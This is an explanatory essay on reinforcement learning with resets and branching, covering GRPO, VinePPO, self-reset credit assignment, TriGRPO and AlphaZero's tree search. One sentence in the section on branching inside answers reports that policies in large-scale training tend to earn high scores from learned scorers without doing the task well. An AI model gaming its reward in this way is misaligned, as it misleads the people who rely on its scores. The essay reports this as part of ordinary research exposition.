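# Learning from many rollouts of the same state and learning along a single life

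## What a reset gives a learner that a single life does not

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a score for the results. At each step the learner is in a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, the situation changes, and it receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went (often zero until the end). Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. A policy normally assigns probabilities to actions, so the same learner may act differently in the same state at different times. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a given state to an end point. When a task is divided into separate attempts that each start afresh, each attempt is an *episode*.

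Language models fit this description easily. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) takes the state to be the prompt plus the reasoning written so far, and the action to be the next step of reasoning. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody could write down the full state of a toddler crossing a room, which would include posture, tiredness, how soft the carpet is and where the dog is.

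The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average total reward a policy collects from that state onward. Suppose a model halfway through an arithmetic problem reaches the right answer in 60% of its rollouts from that point, so V(s) = 0.6. If it succeeds 90% of the time after writing a particular next line, that line has an action value, Q(s, a), of 0.9 and an *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), of 0.3. Training changes the policy by adjusting the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage become less probable. The difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which actions were responsible for an outcome, since a wrong final answer doesn't show which of forty lines contained the mistake.

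A *reset* puts the environment back into an earlier state while the learner keeps what it has learned. For example, it can undo a fall or a lost game without undoing the effect on the policy. Rollouts that start from the same state are *same-state rollouts*, and each continuation actually run from that state is a *branch*. The environment determines how freely a learner can produce branches.

### Four kinds of access

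*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three protocols for a learner that works with a simulator, all of which let the learner return at least to the start. A *single life* is more restrictive than any of them because it allows no return at all.

| Access | What the learner may do | Names in the literature | Examples |
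|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken stream | Carry on from wherever it is | Continuing or non-episodic setting | A toddler; a robot on hardware, left to itself |
| Restart from a starting state | Also abandon an attempt and begin again at the start | Online access, episodic setting | A robot on hardware, with something or someone to put it back |
| Return to any visited state | Also go back to any state already reached and continue differently | Local access, local simulator | A game emulator; a physics simulator; a language model answering a prompt |
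| Query of any state at will | Also name any state and action, visited or not, and receive a sample of what follows | Random access, generative model, global simulator | A language model, since any text can serve as a beginning; a physics simulator, for configurations that are physically valid |

Each row of the table allows everything the rows above it allow. A learner that may query any state can choose to query only states it has visited, so Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) rank the local simulator as the weaker form in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. They also study a variant outside the table, in which a designer supplies a spread of useful starting states. This helps a good deal in theory, but someone has to know beforehand where the useful states are.

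The access in the last row is mostly a tool for theorists. Kearns and Singh first studied it in 1999, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which starts its own analysis with it, calls it "a substantial simplification of practical scenarios". The problem, as Yin and colleagues explain, is that a learner may not know which states are possible. To query a simulated robot arm in any state, it would need to know which combinations of position and velocity are physically possible. For a video game, it would need to know which images the game can produce. *Saved-state access*, the third row, avoids this problem because any state the learner has visited must be possible. It is also easy to implement, since the programmer can save a checkpoint of the simulator and load it later. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of Go-Explore,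 a program that returns to saved points in Atari games.

A trainer can restart a language model from any intermediate point without a checkpoint file, because the model's states are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that can be fed back in. *VinePPO* (2024) builds its training method on this property. The trainer can also feed in text that the model would never have written, which puts the model in the last row as well. But if the model's output sends an email or deletes a file, the state also includes the mailbox or the disk, which the text alone can't restore.

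Whether a physical robot belongs in the first or second row depends on its surroundings. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) lists how earlier projects handled resets: a person put things back by hand, the robot followed a scripted routine, a second robot put things back, or engineers built a mechanical device to do it. The scripted routines usually worked for only one task and were so brittle that a person still had to watch. As Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) point out in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, real resets also take time, during which the robot can do nothing useful.

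A toddler gets no resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes humans and animals as learning in "a continual, non-episodic world", and Farrahi and Mahmood add that in such a stream every state depends on past states. The closest formal counterpart is the "single-life" learner in *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). It gets one long trial to complete a task, without resets or human help, in an environment that differs in some way from the one it knows. This is still easier than an actual life, because the learner starts with data from a related environment and the definition assumes that it can recover from any mistake.

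A learner that can return to earlier states during training may not be able to do so once trained. Tree-search programs, which look ahead by trying out moves from the current position, ordinarily rely on a simulator in both training and play. The method of Yin and colleagues uses saved states only in training, and the finished policy must act without them.

### What the word "reset" bundles together

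Reset access usually lets a learner repeat a state exactly, undo consequences, compare alternatives, and pool the experience of many copies in one set of weights, though a learner can have some of these abilities without the others.

Exact repetition can be hard, even for text. While a language model writes, the software that runs it stores intermediate results for the text so far. Re-feeding the same text makes the software compute those results again, possibly adding numbers in a different order, which gives very slightly different sums because computers round as they add. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect of this using school arithmetic problems and three small models. At points where a model had nearly chosen a different token, Matteson sampled continuations from the chosen token and from its closest rival, and took the difference in success rate as the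 chosen token's credit. In the main run, repeating the whole estimate from the stored results changed its sign (positive, negative or zero) in 15.1% of the eligible cases, while repeating it from re-fed text changed the sign in 33.8%.

Most of those changes were moves to or from zero, and the errors showed no consistent direction, so they should have little effect on averages over many points. They make it harder to identify individual decisive tokens reliably. When Matteson switched to computing routines whose order of addition does not depend on how the software batches its work, the estimates were identical at all 395 points. The percentages come from only one set of problems, but that last test leaves little doubt about the cause of the discrepancy. A language model's trainer can therefore repeat a computation exactly with the right software, and closely without it.

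A reset undoes the consequences of a learner's actions, which changes what is worth learning. Farrahi and Mahmood worked with a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, which the simulator stands upright again after every fall. They treated its experience as one continuing stream, in which a fall and the return to standing were just another event. Under the original reward, the robot scored highest by diving forward, falling and starting upright again, since a dive is faster than a hop. It went back to hopping after they removed the constant reward for staying up and subtracted 500 points for each fall. Without resets, a learner cannot recover from some mistakes. In the simulations of *Leave no Trace* (2017), a robot arm can knock its puck out of reach and two running robots can jump off a cliff, and the learner then stays stuck until it is reset from outside.

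A reset can undo an outcome without restoring the exact starting state. Carrying a fallen robot back to its mark undoes the fall, but the battery is lower, the joints are warmer and the feet are a few millimetres off. It is also possible to repeat a state exactly without undoing anything, by starting a thousand simulated copies from one saved state.

Resetting to the same state lets a trainer compare alternatives, but does not require it. A learner may restart from the same place ten thousand times and use only each attempt's own score. Samanta and colleagues return to a point inside a failed piece of reasoning, sample several continuations, and credit the differences in outcome to the text written after that point. Reasoning models are commonly trained in a similar way, by comparing whole answers to one prompt. *VinePPO* averages the results of its extra continuations only to estimate the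 value of the intermediate state, and does not use the continuations directly to update the policy.

Pooling experience depends less on resets than the other advantages do. Samanta and colleagues collect one group of rollouts from the prompt and another from the later point, and use both to train a single policy. Pooling would also work if the copies had started in unrelated places. For example, robots in different buildings could send their experience to one shared network without ever being reset. Toddlers cannot pool experience this way, so what one learns reaches another only through imitation or teaching.

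A robot that learns badly without resets may lack repeated states to compare, or it may lack help getting out of unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues observe that in episodic learning a reset provides that help, whereas in a single life the learner has to find its own way back. Only an experiment that removes one of these benefits at a time can distinguish the two explanations.

### One unit, two treatments

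Statisticians met the problem of comparing alternatives long before machine learning did. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave it the name it still carries. Take a unit *u*, which may be a person, a plot of land or a piece of equipment, and two treatments, *t* and *c*. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome if the unit receives *t*, and Y_c(u) for the outcome if it receives *c*. The causal effect of *t* on this unit, relative to *c*, is

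Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

The *fundamental problem of causal inference* is that nobody can observe the outcomes of both treatments on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, the child has a test score for that programme, and nobody can observe the score the other would have produced. Even flicking a light switch to see what it does relies on the assumption that the light would not have changed by itself. Someone who had just watched the light flicker on and off by itself would hesitate to conclude that the switch controlled it.

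Holland describes two ways around the problem. The scientific solution assumes sameness, either over time or between units. If the response to *c* does not depend on when it is applied (*temporal stability*), and receiving *c* does not affect the later response to *t* (*causal transience*), then one can try both on the same unit, one after the other. Alternatively, two units may be so alike that one can stand in for the other (*unit homogeneity*). The statistical solution randomly assigns some units to *t* and others to *c*, and estimates the average effect over the population instead of the effect on a single unit. Holland warns that where effects vary widely, this average may be irrelevant to a particular unit of interest.

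A perfect reset makes the first group of assumptions true by construction. Restoring the saved state removes every trace of the earlier attempt from the environment, and copying that state produces identical units. Brady Neal explains in an undated post, *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, that the problem does not arise inside a computer program. If a learner in some state has three possible actions, the experimenter can run the program three times from that state, with everything else fixed, including the random seed, and observe all three outcomes. Outside a program, a second try, such as a child's second attempt at a step, measures the combined effect of the first action, the wait after it, and the second action.

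A reset restores the environment but deliberately preserves what the learner has learned. If the policy changes between two rollouts, any difference in their outcomes may therefore reflect the learning as well as the action. Trainers avoid this by sampling all the continuations they want to compare before updating the policy. A toddler cannot postpone learning from the first attempt until the second is over.

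### Three things called counterfactual

Writers on reinforcement learning often call alternative continuations "counterfactual", a word that covers three different operations. For example, after losing a game of backgammon, a player could return to an earlier position, try a different move and play on with new dice rolls. If the player had recorded the original rolls, they could instead try the different move and replay the game with those same rolls. Or they could imagine how the game would have gone after the different move.

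A reset lets a trainer sample a new continuation from the same state, which is what Samanta and colleagues mean by a counterfactual group of rollouts. Any single continuation may do well by luck, so the trainer needs several to estimate the average result of an action in that state. This average is narrower than Holland's, which is taken over a population of different units, but it still does not give the action's effect in one particular run.

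Replaying a language model's output with the same luck requires reusing the random numbers behind its word choices. One standard way to sample a token, the Gumbel-max trick, is to add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and pick the largest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the random numbers from the original run, changes one thing and generates the text again. Another token can then replace the original only if the original has become less likely relative to it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts from finished text and infers random numbers that could have produced it. It reserves the term "counterfactual" for replays that hold the random numbers fixed, following Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which puts intervention, or stepping in to change something, on a separate, lower level.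 By that standard, most of what reinforcement learning researchers call counterfactual is intervention.

Restoring the state and fixing the random numbers are independent choices. Matteson repeated the whole measurement with the same random seeds to isolate the effect of re-feeding, but used different seeds for the two rival tokens within each measurement.

A learner can also imagine an alternative without running it. Samanta and colleagues cite research on biological systems that revisit important decision points in simulation and learn from "what if" outcomes. Because an imagined outcome comes from the learner's own model of the world, it carries over that model's errors. Running a real branch can show the learner a fact that the model lacked.

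### Kind, or cost and amount

Competence learned from branches may differ in kind from competence learned along one life, or only in efficiency or amount. *Competence* here means what a system can do across circumstances, not how well it performs once. If the difference is one of efficiency, both routes lead to the same abilities, but branches get there with less time, danger or wasted effort. If it is one of amount, branches produce more of the same abilities within any realistic budget of time and effort. The difference is one of kind only if one route can supply an ability that the other cannot, however long it runs. Two candidates are assigning exact credit to a single action, which might require branches, and recovering from one's own lasting mistakes, which might require a single life.

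## Many completions from one prompt

A language model is easiest to branch at the prompt, because every attempt at a question starts from the same text. A trainer can sample many answers to one question, score them, and make the better ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model on mathematics problems.

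### From scores to an update

For each question, the trainer samples a group of G completions from the current policy and gives each a score, r_i, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a completion is its score relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three of eight completions are correct. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct completion has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. (Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

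GRPO gives every token in a completion that completion's advantage, A. To keep the policy change small, it computes the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one, and maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 does not increase the objective further. The original method also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

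Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. One correct answer among eight gets +2.65, and one wrong answer among eight gets −2.65. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or didn't divide at all. All three versions subtract the group mean.

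If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when questions are very easy or very hard. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and even with groups of 64, 53% contain none. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and Khatri and colleagues also filter out groups whose scores are all the same. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) instead varies the number of completions from one prompt to another.

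Scoring errors can give such a group a false training signal. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) considers a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct answers. In 57% of groups of eight correct answers, at least one answer appears worse than the others. If the grader fails exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35, although all eight are equally good.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 completions per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which did much to popularise the method, used 16 completions for each of 32 questions at every step. The paper's DeepSeek-R1-Zero model, trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

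Recent papers use between 8 and 128 completions per prompt. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses 8, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses 32. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses 128 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 64 for models with 4 to 14 billion. It also reports results for groups of 16 completions after the same number of training steps. With ordinary GRPO, the 14-billion model's best score on the 2024 AIME was 40.1% with groups of 64 and 31.1% with groups of 16, but the larger groups took four times as many completions. The 8-billion model scored 27.4% with groups of 64 and 27.6% with groups of 16. Khatri and colleagues mostly used groups of 16, and found that sizes from 8 to 32 gave essentially the same curve of performance against computing power.

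### What the shared prompt buys

Suppose a trainer wants to know which of two actions is better. The outcome of each trial depends on the action, the difficulty of the situation, and chance. Difficulty has variance T across situations, and chance adds variance S. The trainer tries each action K times and subtracts one average outcome from the other.

If all trials start from one state, difficulty adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out when they are subtracted. Each average has variance S/K, so their difference has variance 2S/K. If every trial starts in a new, unrelated situation, nothing cancels, and the variance of the difference is 2(S + T)/K. With S = 1 and T = 9, these variances are 2/K and 20/K. The second comparison therefore needs ten times as many trials to be equally precise, such as 100 of each action instead of 10.

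The saving applies to one state only. If the better action differs from state to state, trainers can't learn it for every state from one prompt, however many trials they run, so they also need many prompts. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* compares the effects of reducing prompts and reducing completions, using an error measure for models that may decline to answer. On unfamiliar tests, the error was 0.41 with 48 prompts per batch and 32 completions per prompt. Halving the completions raised it to 0.42, while cutting the prompts to 16 raised it to 0.48. However, the paper's method ranks completions across the whole batch, so ordinary GRPO may be less sensitive to the number of prompts.

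A learner that can't return to the same state can still remove some of the variance caused by difficulty by predicting how hard each state is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state, and compares outcomes with that estimate. If a critic accounted for 90% of the variance in difficulty, the remaining T in the example would be 0.9, and the comparison would need 1.9 times as many trials instead of ten. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token earns a score. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which requires extra sampling but no learned prediction. The tenfold figure therefore applies to a learner that can't predict difficulty at all, and a learner can narrow the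 gap with experience.

The same arithmetic applies to luck in the environment. An agent that uses software tools may fail because a tool was out of service. Sakib gave all completions of a prompt the same schedule of tool faults so that this luck would also cancel. If the faults contribute variance E to the score and everything else contributes P, the difference between two completions' scores has variance 2P with a shared schedule and 2(E + P) with separate ones.

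More precise comparisons do not guarantee better updates. The update multiplies each advantage by a direction in which to move the weights, and one unlucky draw shared by the whole group can leave the group with no signal. In a small example that Sakib calculates exactly, sharing the random draws cuts the variance of score differences by 9% but makes the variance of the update 2.2 times as large. In training runs with a 2-billion-parameter agent, sharing tool faults raised final success by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three pairs of runs, but did not meet Sakib's preregistered standard for faster learning.

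### Moving the branch point inside the answer

Branching at the prompt treats a whole answer as one action. If the only mistake in a forty-line solution is on line 31, GRPO also makes the thirty correct lines before it less probable. *DeepSeekMath* cautions that rewarding only the end of a solution may not be enough for complex mathematics, and tries a second model that scores each step. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned scoring models for reasoning tasks, because a policy in large-scale training tends to find ways to earn high scores without doing the task well.

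With more branches, a trainer can measure the value of a step without a scoring model. Schulman and colleagues described this method, called *vine*, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). The trainer runs the policy once, returns to some of the states it visited, tries several actions from each, and follows each action to see how it turns out. Vine also uses the same random numbers for the actions it compares, as Sakib does with tool faults.

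VinePPO adapted this to language models. It samples extra continuations from the points between reasoning steps to estimate the value at each point. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.

These estimates are noisy. With eight continuations at each point and scores of 0 or 1, the typical error in the difference between two values can reach 0.25, so a step that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 is hard to tell from one that does nothing. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

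### Random resets and chosen ones

Samanta and colleagues use the extra continuations on failed answers. They pair four answers from the prompt with four continuations from a cut inside a failed answer. Each set of four has its own mean and standard deviation. The update for the second set leaves out the text before the cut, because all four continuations share it.

They test two ways of choosing the cut. *Random-Reset Policy Optimization* (RRPO) picks a step at random. *Self-Reset Policy Optimization* (SRPO) shows the model its own failed answer, divided into numbered steps, and prompts it to identify the first wrong one. SRPO then restarts just before that step.

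Their theorem explains why the choice should matter. Call a state *improvable* if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, and let p be the chance that a state the policy visits is improvable. When few states are improvable and the rest offer almost no gain, the average gain available across randomly chosen states may be as small as τp. Measuring a quantity takes a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of its size, so random resets need on the order of 1/(τp)² samples. Resets aimed only at improvable states need on the order of 1/τ², which is fewer by a factor of 1/p², or a hundred if one state in ten is improvable. The guaranteed improvement from each update also grows in proportion to 1/p.

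The theorem assumes an infallible test for improvable states. Finding each accepted state still takes about 1/p tests, which the sample count excludes on the grounds that a test takes much less compute than a rollout. The result also covers only one update, not a whole course of training.

In the experiments, the model's own judgement replaced the infallible test. Samanta and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with about eight completions per prompt for every method. They tested the trained models on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten with Qwen and six with OLMo. Random resets did about as well as GRPO overall, but on physics and materials science they did better with Qwen and worse with OLMo.

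Oddly, SRPO raised Qwen's score in physics but not on olympiad problems, the kind used in training. On olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. In physics it scored 26.6% before training, 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, although the SRPO figure had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across runs. Better credit for steps in olympiad solutions should help with olympiad problems first, so something else may explain part of the gain in physics.

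The programming results are easier to interpret. On 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or random resets, and its final pass rate was higher. The models were trained and tested on the same problems, with separate test cases held back for evaluation, so the results measure speed of learning, not transfer to new problems.

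Samanta and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to check the chosen cuts. About half of the cuts came at or before the first real error. At least one of the four continuations was correct for 28.7% of these cuts, compared with 16.3% of the cuts that left an error in the retained text.

### Where newer methods branch

Two later methods choose their branch points without asking the model to find its mistake. *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in, but makes it write from left to right during training. The method branches early in an answer, at line or sentence breaks where the model is most uncertain about the next token. The continuations are scored against one another, as in GRPO, and their average scores are also used to credit each segment of the original answer separately, as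 in VinePPO. To limit the effect of noise, the method shrinks small changes in value. With eight continuations per point, a measured gain of 0.3 counts as about 0.18.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriGRPO, a method for training agents that act over many turns. TriGRPO stores successful attempts at the current task. When another attempt reaches a state that a successful one also passed through, but is about to take a different action, the trainer starts a branch that takes the successful attempt's action and then continues freely.

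Zhao and colleagues prove that such a substitution helps on average. If h is the policy's chance of success from a state, the expected gain is the variance of the success rate across its actions, divided by h. For example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time, so that h = 0.6. Three-quarters of its successes come from the better action, so copying the action from a random success succeeds 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of the time, a gain of 0.15. The proof requires the two states to match in everything that affects the future, including the time left.

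The table gives success rates in per cent for both methods. Its third column gives results for the same kind of training with completions branching only from the prompt.

| Method and model | Test | From the prompt only | With inner branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, LLaDA 8B | GSM8K, school arithmetic | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| | MATH-500, contest mathematics | 46.0 | 46.6 |
| | HumanEval, programming | 50.6 | 51.8 |
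| | MBPP, programming | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 72.8 | 88.3 |
| The same, 3B | ALFWorld | 72.9 | 93.8 |
| The same, 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 93.8 |
| The same, 1.5B | Questions needing several searches | 11.3 | 26.6 |
| The same, 3B | Questions needing several searches | 31.8 | 38.3 |

TriGRPO's gains on ALFWorld are much larger, but they come from more than branching. TriGRPO also trains the model to imitate the borrowed actions, and it compares each attempt with past results on related tasks, so it has a training signal even when a whole group fails. The figures are the best scores reached during training, on only 128 household tasks. ForkGRPO's gains are about a point or less, from a single run per task. However, it generated 19% to 28% fewer tokens in total on the arithmetic task because it trained for half as many updates.

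A more careful experiment by Jia and colleagues isolates the effect of where completions branch. They gave a partly trained model ten more updates in each of five runs, always with 32 scored completions per question. Accuracy on school arithmetic was 89.14% when all 32 started from the prompt and 90.31% when the method spread them over the prompt and three uncertain points within a completion. When fixed positions replaced the uncertain points, accuracy was 89.10%, no better than starting every completion from the prompt.

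Random branching in agents gave a similar result. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Tree-GRPO, which expands attempts at random points. On household tasks, Tree-GRPO scored 86.7%, 77.3% and 77.3% with the three model sizes. That was well above GRPO for the smallest model, somewhat above it for the next and no better for the largest. Together with the random resets of Samanta and colleagues, these results suggest that returning to an earlier state helps little unless the training method has some basis for choosing that state.

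Other methods make useful branches easier to get by changing what happens after the model returns to an earlier state. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model diagnose a failed attempt in writing, then restart at the point of failure with the diagnosis as guidance. They delete the guidance before training on the result, so that the model learns to act well without it. They report relative gains of 5% to 52% over other methods on agent and mathematics tasks. Because the guidance is part of the text, the retry starts from a different state than the original attempt, and a better outcome may be due to the guidance.

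In *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026) compare two completions of the same partly finished answer without additional multi-step generation. A diffusion model already calculates probabilities for every remaining blank at each step. The trainer stores these probabilities, samples two complete fillings from them, and compares their scores. This improved two existing training methods on mathematics, Sudoku and number puzzles. It is a cruder test of the state, though, because each sampled filling completes all the blanks at once instead of letting the model revise its predictions as it goes.

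### One score for a long answer

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to this style of training in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. If a model takes several wrong turns in a long solution but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces every token, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", and said that a person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

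A score of right or wrong does carry little information, at most one bit for an answer that in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's case could run to 32,768 tokens, before the limit was doubled late in training. But the resulting errors are mostly noise. A detour that makes no difference to success turns up in both failed and successful answers, so over many groups the updates that discourage it and those that encourage it tend to cancel. Sakib's analysis includes the standard proof that the expected update points in the right direction if each completion's score is compared with the average of the others. (Dividing by the standard deviation makes this only approximately true.) Karpathy's objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about waste, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise on the AIME shows how much a model can learn despite that waste.

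Branching inside answers partly solves this problem by scoring parts of an answer separately. In SRPO and R3L, the model also rereads its failed attempt and looks for the mistake, which is something like the review Karpathy had in mind. The review is limited by the model's judgement, and about half of the cuts in the check by Samanta and colleagues came too late.

### Whether the training adds ability

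Yue, Chen and colleagues made a more fundamental criticism in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models solved more problems when k was large. This suggested that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

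For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single try has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 tries per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. This outcome is possible with GRPO because, at a 2% success rate, a group of 16 completions contains no correct answer 72% of the time. Those groups do nothing to reinforce the rare solution, while updates from other problems change the same weights.

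Later work challenged both the measurement and the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that with enough tries a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers whose reasoning another model judged sound, the trained model stayed ahead at large k on recent AIME problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for around 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks and also reported gains at large k, including on some tasks that the original model failed on every try. Khatri and colleagues provide indirect support. They found that success rates levelled off at different heights under different training recipes, and that computing the model's output probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling on average success from 52% to 61%. A poor result may therefore reflect the recipe rather than the method.

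This dispute is hard to settle with contest problems, because a model that fails a few hundred tries may still have the ability. For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. They first taught the model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two, while a model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not. Comparing completions can only select among answers that the current policy produces, but each update changes the policy, so the next group can contain answers that the original model would almost never have written.

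## Searching from saved states: Monte Carlo tree search and Go-Explore

Board games are easy to branch. A program can copy a chess position, try a move, see what follows and return to the copy, because the rules determine exactly where each move leads. But a typical position has about thirty legal moves, each with about as many replies, so the program can't try every sequence. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses the results of earlier branches to decide which ones to extend. In game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the search also produces the data that the neural network learns from.

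DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games by playing against itself, starting from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

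### How the search chooses its branches

AlphaZero has one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability P for each move and a value v, an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For each move in the tree, the program records how often it has tried the move and Q, the average value of the positions that followed. One pass through the tree, called a simulation, has four steps:

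1. *Select.* From the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. *Expand.* It adds that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* The network reads the position once and outputs its value and the probabilities of the moves available there.
4. *Back up.* The program adds the value to the average of every move on the path and raises each move's visit count by one. It flips the sign for alternate moves, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

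The most promising move is the one that maximises

Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + visits),

where "visits" counts the tries of that move, "total visits" counts the tries of all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability or few visits.

Suppose c = 1 and there are two moves. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 8 visits and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.4, 2 visits and an average value of 0.45. The square root of the ten visits is 3.16, so A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3.16/9 = 0.71 and B scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 3.16/3 = 0.87. The search tries B, even though A has the higher average and the higher probability. If the new position is worth 0.75 to the player choosing the move, B's average rises to 0.55. If B's average instead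 stayed at 0.45, the search would try B once more and then return to A.

The second term also makes the search try unlikely moves. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 98% and another 2%, the likely move's average value stays at 0.50, and an untried move is given a value of zero. With c = 1, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 720 simulations. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the probabilities at the current position, so that the search doesn't always start from the same favourites. GRPO has no such mechanism for trying unlikely answers.

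The original AlphaGo evaluated new positions partly by playing the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy. AlphaZero relies on the network's value estimate unless a branch reaches the end of the game, so most of its branches are only a few moves long. This saves a lot of computation, but an inaccurate estimate will mislead the search. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions largely cancels such errors, but this works only if some estimates are too high and others too low.

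### How the network learns from the tree

During training, AlphaZero picks its actual move at random, in proportion to the visit counts. Suppose 800 simulations in the example end with 200 visits to A and 600 to B. The program plays B with a probability of 0.75, and stores the visit shares, π = (0.25, 0.75), as the training target for that position. When the game is over, it also stores the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

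(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here p stands for the network's own move probabilities. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares. It is 0.81 at the old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave A 0.25 and B 0.75.

The visit shares usually favour much stronger moves than the network would choose by itself, so the AlphaGo Zero paper calls the search a "policy improvement operator". Training on these shares makes the network better at guiding the next search, which then produces better training targets.

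This way of learning avoids GRPO's problem of giving a long answer only one score. The result of a game affects the move probabilities only through the value estimate, so a good move in a lost game can still be a training target. Each position also provides a target for every legal move.

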